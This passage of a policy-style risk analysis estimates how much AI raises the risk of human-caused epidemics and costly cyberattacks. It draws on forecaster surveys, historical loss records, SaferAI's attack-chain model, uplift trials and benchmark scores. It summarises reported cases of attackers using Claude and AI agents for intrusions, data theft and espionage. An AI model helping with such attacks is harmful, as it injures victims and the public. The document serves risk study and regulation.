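One explanation is that beginners account for only part of the risk. If a third of the 0.3% came from people like the trial's participants, and the rest from states, trained scientists and laboratory accidents, a fivefold gain for beginners would raise their share from 0.1% to 0.5% and the total to 0.7%, which matches the forecasters' answer. In Righetti's model, AI similarly multiplies the number of capable people by 11 but the risk by only seven, because people with doctorates already account for most of the risk and gain least from AI.

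The additional people who succeed may also be worse at everything else an attack requires. In the 2025 survey, the median expert thought that only about 10% of science graduates could obtain the genetic material they would need, even without mandatory screening. If this obstacle stops the same share of everyone, it lowers the risk at every level of skill but does not flatten the curve. It flattens the curve only if it stops the newly capable more often than others, and the survey can't show whether it does.

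Some forecasters may also have factored in how the world would respond. If a trial in 2026 found that a quarter of beginners could do this work, developers and governments would have two years to tighten safeguards before the year of the forecast. Forecasters who expected them to do so would give a lower figure than those who assumed policy would not change. The no-rule baseline in a cost-benefit analysis has to leave out the effects of the proposed rule, and these forecasts may already include them.

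Better odds of success might tempt more people to try, which would have the opposite effect. The forecasters' answers barely curve upwards, so either they expected little of this or the other effects cancelled it out.

### Accidents inside the forecast

Parry and colleagues explain in a footnote that "human-caused" covers accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. The 2025 survey used the same term, so neither 0.3% figure is a rate for misuse alone.

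The published medians do not separate accidents from deliberate attacks, so the share of the forecast due to accidents is unknown. It could be large. No recorded epidemic was caused by a terrorist, but Righetti lists the 1977 influenza pandemic as a possible accidental release. A forecaster who believes that pandemic began with an accident has a precedent for accidents on this scale.

Subtracting a fixed amount for accidents would not solve the problem, because AI could change how often accidents happen. If AI helps more beginners do advanced laboratory work, some well-meaning ones will make mistakes, so part of the rise from 0.3% to 0.7% may come from accidents. AI could also make accidents rarer by giving good safety advice. A rule aimed at malicious users would do little to prevent accidents, while a rule on laboratory safety might do a great deal.

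The institute's 2022 tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, collected separate forecasts for state and non-state use of biological weapons. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports totals that add the two together. A survey meant to support a rule on AI misuse would need separate 2028 forecasts for state and non-state use under each AI scenario.

### How far the estimates confirm one another

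The institute's 0.3% and Righetti's 0.15% for lone attackers share people and data, so their closeness does not amount to two independent confirmations of the same risk. Righetti is a co-author of the 2025 survey and used its answers to set his figure for laboratory success, to check how long attackers persist, and to test the harsher of his two AI scenarios. The institute recommended the five superforecasters who reviewed his model, choosing them for the quality of their answers in that survey. Righetti is also a senior author of the Active Site trial, and two of the six specialists who reviewed his model, Sarah Carter and Kathleen Vogel, sat on the trial's advisory board.

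None of this is improper in a small field, and the influence ran mostly one way. The survey's respondents gave their forecasts without seeing Righetti's estimates, whereas his reviewers read his reasoning first. The survey is therefore the more independent check on expert opinion. Its agreement with the model still provides much less support than a second estimate from different people using different evidence would.

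Righetti's figure also leaves out states, larger groups and accidents, which the forecasters could include. If both figures are right, everything he left out adds only about 0.15% a year. Anyone who thinks states or accidents are a bigger danger than that has to conclude that the forecasters' figure is too low or Righetti's is too high.

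## The record of large cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen every day, and victims, insurers and governments keep some track of what they cost, so forecasters have data on them but almost none on deliberate epidemics. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) extrapolates from surveys of victims in Britain and the United States to the whole world, and estimates losses at about $200 billion a year for individuals and another $200 billion for businesses. AI could do great damage without causing a catastrophe, since raising these losses by a tenth would add $40 billion a year.

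Catastrophic cyberattacks are far rarer than everyday cybercrime. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collected public estimates for 24 events since 1998 that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million each in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion, less than the other estimate for a single year of everyday cybercrime. Ten cost more than $10 billion, and nine of those happened between 2000 and 2008. The calculations below use $10 billion as their endpoint, which covers only financial losses. An attack that cut off a region's electricity might also kill people, but this record doesn't help estimate how many.

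### What the largest attacks cost

In May 2017, WannaCry locked files on computers around the world and demanded payment to release them. Johansmeyer puts the loss at $4 billion, a figure from the risk-modelling firm Cyence, and gives no breakdown. He cites a news story from 16 May, four days after the attack began, about what losses "could reach", so the number is a forecast. Two months later, Reuters (2017) gave the global cost as $8 billion.

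NotPetya followed in June 2017, spreading from a Ukrainian software firm to large companies in dozens of countries. The damage is usually put at $10 billion, a figure journalists attribute to the White House. In public, the press secretary blamed Russia and spoke only of "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018). Victims reported much smaller losses. An early tally cited by the Council on Foreign Relations was $1.2 billion, and later figures for six of the biggest victims, led by the drug company Merck at $870 million, add up to about $2.3 billion. Most of the $10 billion therefore consists of inferred losses at other companies.

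Johansmeyer mentions a RAND range of $3 billion to $57 billion for NotPetya's losses but sets it aside as an outlier. The three remaining estimates fall between $8 billion and $10 billion, but the $8 billion figure was his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. This uncertainty affects the count of attacks above $10 billion, because NotPetya passes that threshold in 2025 dollars only if the original loss was above about $7.7 billion.

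The costs of the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, are better documented because its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, had to report them to investors. Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* gives a total of $3.09 billion for the year, made up of $2.2 billion in direct response costs and $867 million from disruption to the business. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Cyberattack could cost UnitedHealth Group up to $1.6B this year*, the direct response costs include restoring the systems and suspending some rules that limit which care the insurer pays for, while the disruption costs are lost revenue and the cost of keeping the idle operation ready to restart.

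Some of that money went to hospitals and doctors, so it was a cost to the company but not a loss to society. But the total leaves out what the hospitals and doctors lost while they could not get paid. UnitedHealth Group's loans to them give some idea of the scale. The loans reached $9.03 billion, of which about $4.5 billion had been repaid by the end of the year (UnitedHealth Group 2025). Johansmeyer still lists the attack at $1.6 billion, the top of the company's first forecast.

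The best estimate of the cost of the 2025 cyberattack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover is £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. The estimate comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber events, and its range is £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom, according to ITPro. CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn* lists the costs included: about £108 million a week in lost profit and fixed costs at the company, the rebuilding of its computer systems, and losses among suppliers, dealers and local businesses. The attack affected more than 5,000 organisations. The factories, which normally make around 1,000 cars a day, stayed shut for over a month (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*).

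| Attack | Estimated loss | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion or $8 billion | Worldwide, no breakdown |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion ($3–57 billion) | Worldwide, mostly inferred |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.09 billion | The parent company's own costs |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion (£1.6–2.1 billion) | Britain only, including suppliers and dealers |

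These totals are not comparable because they don't all count the same losses. The Centre's estimate for Jaguar Land Rover includes losses to everyone downstream, and the same method would put the cost of the Change Healthcare attack well above $3 billion.

The attacks of 2026 do not have damage estimates yet. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, lists breaches at FIFA and on a US Air Force cloud platform, an incident that forced Britain's welfare department to take online benefits and pensions services offline, and the April breach of Canvas, an education platform that serves more than 8,000 institutions, but gives no cost for any of them. Even the number of people affected by the Canvas breach is disputed. The attackers claimed the records of 275 million people, while public filings confirm about 18,400. Ransoms sometimes become public, but they show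 little about the damage. For example, CSIS's *Who Pays?* reports that a law firm paid $19 million in 2026.

### One attack in ten years

NotPetya is the only cyberattack from 2017 to 2026 that cost at least $10 billion, provided none of the 2026 attacks turns out to have done so. One such attack in ten years is a rate of 0.1 a year. The Poisson model used for the epidemic range gives a 95% interval of 0.0025 to 0.56 attacks a year, or from one every 400 years to more than one every two years. At the upper end, the chance of at least one attack in any given year is 43%. The Jeffreys prior would raise the central estimate to 0.15 attacks a year.

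Ten years is a round number, and the window happens to begin six months before the only attack in it. If nothing comparable has happened by July 2027, the same method will give a count of zero for the previous ten years, and an analyst will again be able to state only an upper bound, as in biology.

Western governments attributed both 2017 attacks to intelligence services. A state that can already write such software has less to gain from AI than a criminal gang does, so even a firm estimate of how often states launch these attacks would be a poor starting point for estimating how much AI helps other attackers.

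### From $10 billion to $100 billion

No attack in the record has cost $100 billion. To estimate how likely one is, an analyst can assume a power law, the type of curve Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorist attacks:

yearly rate at $100 billion = yearly rate at $10 billion × 10^(−exponent)

An exponent of 1 means that attacks ten times as costly are ten times as rare. Starting from the three rates above, the formula gives:

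| Exponent | From 0.25% a year | From 10% a year | From 56% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08% | 3.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.025% | 1% | 5.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.008% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The smallest and largest corner values in the table differ by a factor of more than 2,000, mostly because there is only one event to count.

Johansmeyer's list allows a rough check on the exponent. The standard estimate divides the number of events above a threshold by the sum of the natural logarithms of each loss divided by that threshold. For the ten events above $10 billion, this is 10 ÷ 9.7, or about 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.75. The absence of a $100 billion attack also counts against the low end of that interval. If the exponent were 0.5, nearly a third of attacks that pass $10 billion should also pass $100 billion, and the chance that all ten would stay below $100 billion is only about 2%. If the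 exponent were 1, that chance would be 35%.

The inputs are poor, though. Many of the 93 estimates come from popular articles that copied one another, and for several of the largest events Johansmeyer relies on Mi2g, a security firm whose critics accused it of spreading fear. For the Klez virus, he chose Mi2g's $18.9 billion over a group of estimates around $9 billion. He acknowledges that the process is subjective. If the losses from 2000 to 2008 were half what he lists, only five of the nine events above $10 billion would still exceed that amount.

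The exponent matters even more for the expected annual loss. At 1 or below, a power law has no finite average because larger attacks don't become rare fast enough to offset their size, so the analyst has to set a maximum loss per attack. If attacks above $10 billion occur at a rate of 10% a year and the maximum is $1 trillion, they would cost an average of $19 billion a year at an exponent of 0.5, $5.6 billion at 1 and $2.8 billion at 1.5. Raising the maximum to $10 trillion barely changes the estimate at 1.5 but more than triples the estimate at 0.5, to $62 billion. A regulator's estimate at the low exponent would therefore depend mostly on the chosen maximum.

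Insurers also estimate the cost of hypothetical attacks. In 2017, Cyence and the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that an attack on a cloud provider, a company that runs computing for thousands of others, would cost $53 billion on average and as much as $121.4 billion, which Fortune (2017) compared with $108 billion for Hurricane Katrina. In an insurance stress test described by Security Boulevard (2019), a worldwide ransomware attack cost almost $200 billion. Johansmeyer cites two larger Lloyd's scenarios, in which a blackout in the north-eastern United States costs $243 billion to more than $1 trillion and an attack on the financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years.

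These estimates give the size of an attack, and the curve can give its likelihood. With a 10% rate and an exponent of 1, the yearly chance is about 0.8% for a $121 billion attack, 0.1% for $1 trillion and 0.03% for $3.5 trillion. Johansmeyer gives such extreme predictions little credibility because they extrapolate so far from a thin record. His doubt is reasonable, since the largest loss he found, $73 billion from the 2003 SoBig virus, is a fiftieth of the largest scenario. But an attack with a 0.1% yearly chance would be missing from a 28-year record about 97% of the time, so its absence is only weak evidence that the chance is lower.

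### Which years to count

The rate also depends on the years an analyst chooses.

| Years counted | Attacks of $10 billion or more | Average a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2008 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.37–1.55 |
| 1998–2025 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.17–0.66 |
| 2009–2023 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.002–0.37 |
| 2017–2026 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.003–0.56 |

Based on the whole record, we would expect an attack of this size about every three years. Johansmeyer thinks using the whole record is a mistake, because catastrophes became much rarer and less costly as companies learned to defend themselves. In an earlier account of the data, he suggested that the worst attack has probably already happened. The decline is hard to dismiss, although exaggerated early estimates would make it look steeper than it was.

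Meanwhile, companies have come to depend on the same few suppliers. The clearest demonstration came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their computers all over the world. Cyence put the cost at $1.7 billion and the analytics firm Parametrix at $5.4 billion. Johansmeyer includes the outage in his list of 24, but it was not an attack, so it should not count towards a rate of attacks. It does show how far one fault can spread through a shared supplier. CrowdStrike tried to restore its customers' systems as fast as it could, whereas an attacker with the same reach would try to keep them down. Johansmeyer argues that the cost of an attack depends largely on how long systems stay down. Data from 2003 can't capture this dependence on shared suppliers.

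Data from recent years would reflect both changes, but they also include attacks made with help from AI. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that AI-enabled breaches rose 56% in a year, which implies a share of about 16% the year before. IBM sells security services, and it isn't always possible to tell whether an attacker used AI. If the one-in-four figure is right, AI has multiplied the number of ordinary breaches by at most 1.33. That assumes none of the AI-enabled breaches would have happened otherwise, so there are 100 breaches for every 75 there would have been. If all of them would have happened anyway, the multiplier is 1. IBM also gives an average cost of $6 million for AI-enabled breaches, against $4.99 million for breaches in general, but attackers may be more likely to use AI on larger targets.

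Counts of attacks in 2026 are also inconclusive. Stevenson cites an insurer's count, in which the number of organisations named on criminals' leak sites rose about 40% in the first nine months of the year, and a privacy group's count, in which breaches fell about 10% in the first half. Both are incomplete, because leak sites mostly list victims who refused to pay and only 21 American states publish the breach reports they receive.

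The recent record is too short to show whether AI has made catastrophic cyberattacks more frequent. No published estimate discussed here puts the damage from any attack since the start of 2024 at $10 billion or more. If attacks that large happened once a decade on average, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none in three years. If AI had tripled that rate, the chance would still be 41%.

The 15 years from 2009 to 2023 are probably the least bad window for estimating a pre-AI rate, which comes to about 7% a year. They begin after the run of early viruses and end before AI gave attackers much help. A window that runs to the present is closer to a no-rule baseline because it already includes some help from AI. Each window contains only one event, so the choice between 7% and 10% matters much less than the width of the intervals.

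### What Anthropic has seen attackers do

AI developers can see some of this misuse directly. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the account holders used Claude to help them prepare by building tools such as malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it to spread through a network they had already broken into.

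Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They say better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more people, including some with little skill, using Claude for live operations. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (correlation 0.28). This is consistent with AI narrowing the gap between beginners and experts, but it doesn't show that the beginners succeeded.

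The scores can't be used in an attack-chain model, which multiplies its inputs. Guru and colleagues add the components of each score so that someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still scores high. That is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but as they point out, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more detail on the outcomes of attacks. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic links the espionage group to one that public reports tie to the Russian state. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.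 In another intrusion, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases do support the view that one person can now reach many more victims. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes the change as cheaper attacks rather than new ones. Stevenson interviewed a security executive who made a similar point about the FIFA breach, in which someone apparently just pretended to be an employee.

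None of these cases comes near a $10 billion loss. Most involve stolen data, whereas the costs at Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover came largely from systems that stopped working. An AI that helps a thief steal from 200 companies instead of 20 does not necessarily make it easier to shut down 200 companies at once. But the cases are not reassuring, because the shared suppliers that make the theft efficient would also make a shutdown very costly.

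### Why bans do not give a rate of harm

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in a year, chosen from a larger number of bans because they had enough detail to analyse. Estimating the total number of malicious accounts would require dividing the full count of bans by the share of malicious users that Anthropic catches, which nobody knows. If it catches 80%, then 832 bans imply about 1,000 malicious accounts, and if it catches 5%, they imply more than 16,000. When bans rise, either attackers or detection may have increased.

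One attacker can also open many accounts or none, so the number of accounts can differ from the number of attackers. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' names. People who use only other companies' models, or models running on their own computers, don't appear in Anthropic's records.

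A ban also doesn't show what harm followed, or what would have happened without the AI. Some banned users had probably only written code, while others had already stolen data. The cases in the September report include victims, but Anthropic picked them as illustrations, as it did the biology cases. An attacker who loses one account may also carry on elsewhere. The Next Web notes that in a surveillance case in Mali, the customer had used Claude to build a system that ran on local models, and it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

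## Nine cyberattack scenarios with and without AI

The record of large cyberattacks is too short to show how much AI has changed the risk. An alternative is to build the estimate up from the stages of an attack, as Righetti did for biology. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a detailed attempt in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues) estimates the expected annual loss from nine types of attack, first without meaningful help from AI and then with it.

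Each estimate is the total worldwide economic loss in a year from one type of attack, counting attacks of any size. Most of these attacks would cause far less than the $10 billion in losses used as an endpoint for the historical record.

| Scenario | Attacker | Estimated loss with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | One amateur with up to $1,000 | Largest increase |
| Data theft for extortion | One to three people with about $10,000 | Increase |
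| Sale of stolen access to other criminals | One to three people with about $10,000 | Increase |
| Disruption of online services | Professional gang with up to $1 million | Increase |
| Ransomware against small firms | Gang of about ten with about $1 million | Increase |
| Ransomware against large firms | Gang of about ten with about $1 million | Decrease |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Highly capable state institution | Increase |
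| Sabotage of a multi-state electricity company | Highly capable state institution | Increase |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top-priority unit of a leading state | Decrease |

Murray and colleagues developed the list with four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that were already common and left out any they did not expect AI to help. An estimated increase in losses for seven of the nine scenarios therefore doesn't mean that AI would increase losses from the same share of all cyberattacks.

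All nine scenarios use the same attack-chain formula:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team based the pre-AI values on past cases and on reports from police, government agencies and security companies. An outside expert reviewed each scenario. Most of the data come from the two or three years before the study, when AI could do few of the relevant tasks.

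### Ransomware against small firms

The study sets out the full calculation for one scenario, in which gangs of about ten people lock and steal the files of firms with $10 million to $50 million in revenue, then demand a ransom. The gangs are affiliates, meaning they use a larger criminal group's software and give it a share of the proceeds.

Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates and assumed that roughly 200 were gangs of this size. They estimated that 40% of those gangs (80) attack firms in this range, that 40% of the 80 (32) both lock and steal files, and that 29% of the 32 get in by the route the scenario assumes. That leaves about ten gangs, with a range from one to 40.

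They estimated how many attacks a gang attempts each year in three ways: 150 from the staff time available, 350 from past successes and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200. Each attempt has to pass nine uncertain stages, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success. Multiplying these chances gives an overall chance of 6.4%.

A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the other $165,000 is the average ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the calculation is:

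10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransom income to cover all affiliates. They got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024.

The number of attempts is the weakest input. Two of the three estimates assume a success rate of about 10%, so they are not independent of the next factor in the formula. The estimate of 350 also assumes that each person in a gang has three or four successes a year. Some of the data behind that assumption are for successes per affiliate, and an affiliate may be a whole gang. If so, a gang would have only three or four successes a year, rather than the 13 implied by the calculation.

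### From test scores to dollars

To add AI to the scenarios, Murray and colleagues reviewed 24 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and chose two to measure what models can do. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. *BountyBench* (2025) tests finding, exploiting and fixing real flaws in 25 software systems. The team used its scores for finding flaws.

The researchers linked each factor in the formula to one of the benchmarks. They then asked experts to estimate what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task and every easier one. The link rests on judgement, because nobody has data connecting a benchmark score to the number of successful attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the general method.

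Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached, nine took part, and they assessed only the scenario of ransomware against small firms. Each expert made about 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence level for each one. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated again.

For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asking it for estimates in each role. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

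The study covers two levels of AI capability. "State of the art" is the level of late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it was given and OpenAI's o3 found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. "Saturation" means an AI system that can solve almost every task in both benchmarks.

The table applies the simple multiplication above to the simulated experts' most likely values. Four of the nine stages already had at least an 85% chance of success, so the team did not ask how AI would change them, and their values are the same with and without AI.

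| Small-firm ransomware | Pre-AI | AI of late 2025 | Both benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected annual loss | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

The AI of late 2025 multiplies the expected loss by about 2.4, and saturation multiplies it by about 5.3. In the middle column, the chance of success rises by a factor of 1.6 and the other three factors rise by between 1.1 and 1.2 each, which together produce the 2.4-fold increase.

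Murray and colleagues get their own results from a simulation like Righetti's, except that each draw takes all its values from the ranges of one randomly chosen expert. If an expert is pessimistic about several factors, those estimates can therefore appear together in the same draw.

For the AI of late 2025, the most common result was a loss of $103 million a year, with a 90% interval from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. At saturation it was $196 million, with an interval from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million can't be compared with the $102 million for the pre-AI case, so their similarity doesn't show that AI had no effect. The $102 million is a simple product of most likely values. The simulation's most common result falls well below such a product because several stages have a substantial chance of going very badly for the attacker.

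### Where the experts disagreed

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance of passing each stage. They also disagreed more about quantities as the imagined AI system became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

The experts also disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some expected AI to bring in new gangs, while others thought the main barrier was being accepted as an affiliate, which can require a large deposit and a reputation. They were unsure whether being good at programming would make a model any better at negotiating a ransom.

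The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. A few extreme draws strongly influence the human result, whose mean is higher than at least three-quarters of the draws.

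The 2.4 in the worked example is therefore probably low compared with the human experts' figure, which may itself be wrong. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the pre-AI value, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

### More risk in seven scenarios, less in two

The estimated loss with late-2025 AI was higher than the pre-AI estimate in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, but their importance varied by scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

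The two decreases, for ransomware against large firms and state espionage, are doubtful. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the pre-AI estimates, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which may also have made some of the seven increases too small.

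They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and consider them more useful for comparing scenarios and showing where experts disagree. The advice is sound, especially for the eight scenarios that no panel of human experts has estimated.

The estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, with no working safeguards, so they can't serve as a no-rule baseline. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If only half of the gangs in the worked example had that access, the multiplier would fall from 2.4 to about 1.7.

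### Whether AI has reached saturation

On 35 of the Cybench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a first-attempt score of 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100%, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the strongest models.

Cybench scores depend on the test conditions. In results collected in *CT0* (2026), a paper on a small cybersecurity model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 Cybench challenges with three attempts at each and a limited budget. Even under those conditions, the best scores rose from below 20% to above 80% in two years.

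No BountyBench score for the current leading models appears to be public. The results on Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page cover ten AI systems and only 28% of the possible combinations of system and task.

This gap matters in the ransomware scenario because BountyBench affects the estimate much more than Cybench does. Each benchmark's scores determine five of the ten factors that AI can change, and BountyBench's five include the number of gangs and attempts. If Cybench is saturated but BountyBench stays at its late-2025 level, the expected loss rises only from $246 million to about $263 million. Nearly all of the remaining increase, to $555 million, depends on BountyBench, for which nobody has published a current score.

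Other tests suggest that a current score would be far above 12.5%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 83.6 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and 93 on CVE-Bench, which tests whether it can exploit known flaws in web applications. The same model scored lower on ExploitGym, a harder test, with 25 under a two-hour limit and 35 under a six-hour limit. The leading models are therefore probably between the study's two levels, and closer to saturation on easier tasks.

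### What a benchmark score leaves out

Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are weak. No benchmark in the study tests persuasion, so the team used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays and the size of the ransom, mainly because some Cybench tasks involve encryption. They acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

Converting a score into a level of AI capability is also crude. The five BountyBench flaws that o3 found ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks and treated the result as equivalent to finding the 14 easiest flaws and no others, though o3 had missed 12 of those 14 and found three harder ones.

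A saturated benchmark also stops distinguishing between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that many early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used tests that both had nearly mastered, so the scores looked similar even though the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks on software flaws. In the SaferAI model, both would be close to the top of the scale and have about the same estimated risk.

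New tests can extend the scale only briefly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported on several new benchmarks in July and quoted a Stanford warning that models now take only months to saturate tests meant to last for years. Each replacement test would need another round of expert estimates, and the human panel for one scenario took weeks or months.

In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one critic suggested that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling it. A member of the SaferAI team agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation and said the team was adding more realistic simulations and records of real incidents.

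### Defenders who never improve

The SaferAI model assumes that AI gives attackers better tools while the firms they attack keep their existing defences. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and they suggest adding defenders to the model in future work.

The omission could change the result. In the worked example, AI multiplies the expected loss by 2.4. Better defences would cancel that increase if they cut an attacker's chance of success by about 9% at each of the nine stages, for example from 60% to 55%. They would also reduce losses from gangs that don't use AI.

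AI can do some defensive work. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find and fix security flaws, the leading model in early November scored 80.36%, and the next two scored about 78%. But the same ability to find flaws helps attackers, and a firm benefits only once it installs the fix. Small firms with few security staff are likely to be slow to install fixes, which gives the study's assumption some support in this scenario. The assumption is harder to justify for electricity companies and weapons makers, which have more money and staff for security.

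Good scores also don't guarantee that people using AI will write good fixes. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a planned controlled study comparing people who fix flaws with and without an AI assistant. Its hypothesis is that AI makes the work faster but the fixes less secure. Until studies like this produce results, modellers have nothing comparable to an uplift measurement for defenders.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which is the industry's own guidance, says that developers must also weigh the help a model gives defenders, because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Regulators should do the same, since restricting a model for everyone could raise some losses while lowering others.

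### People attacking with and without AI

Few controlled studies have measured how much AI helps people attack computer systems. The largest public randomised trial appears to be the one in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on cybersecurity challenges meant to show how much AI would help less skilled attackers.

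The uplift was not statistically significant. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and almost nobody succeeded in the harder challenges. The biology trial was about the same size and had a similar result. In both trials, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

RAND's researchers then compared newer AI agents with humans on offensive cyber tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. That is a large change within a few months of the trial's end, but the researchers compared agents with people and did not run a second trial of people using the agents.

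The difference matters less in cybersecurity than in biology. An agent can do most of an intrusion itself because the work takes place on computers, whereas a beginner with a good biology model still has to do the laboratory work by hand. For tasks that an agent can finish alone, its own success rate is a fair guide to what a beginner could achieve with it. The beginner would still have to get access to a model that will do the work, choose a target and avoid arrest.

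The pattern was different in a 72-hour hacking competition where 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported that the teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as much. Experienced teams gained the most, while less skilled ones did worse.

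Teams chose whether to use AI, so the ones that did may have been better or more motivated to begin with. The 1.4 is close to the 1.6 by which AI raises the chance of success in the worked example, but this means little because the competition counted completed challenges, not successful attacks. The competition does count against the view of SaferAI's simulated experts that AI would hinder the most skilled attackers, because the experienced teams benefited most from AI.

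### What the British government's tests found

AISI also tests models without human participants. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months in cybersecurity. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8 times at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second.

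Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that a later version of Mythos had completed all of AISI's simulated attacks.

These results suggest that the study's late-2025 level of AI is out of date, but they do not provide a new risk multiplier. A longer time horizon could raise the chance of success, the number of attempts or both, and AISI's tests don't measure how many more people would attack. The tests also cover the strongest models, some of which the public cannot use.

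### From everyday crime to a $10 billion attack

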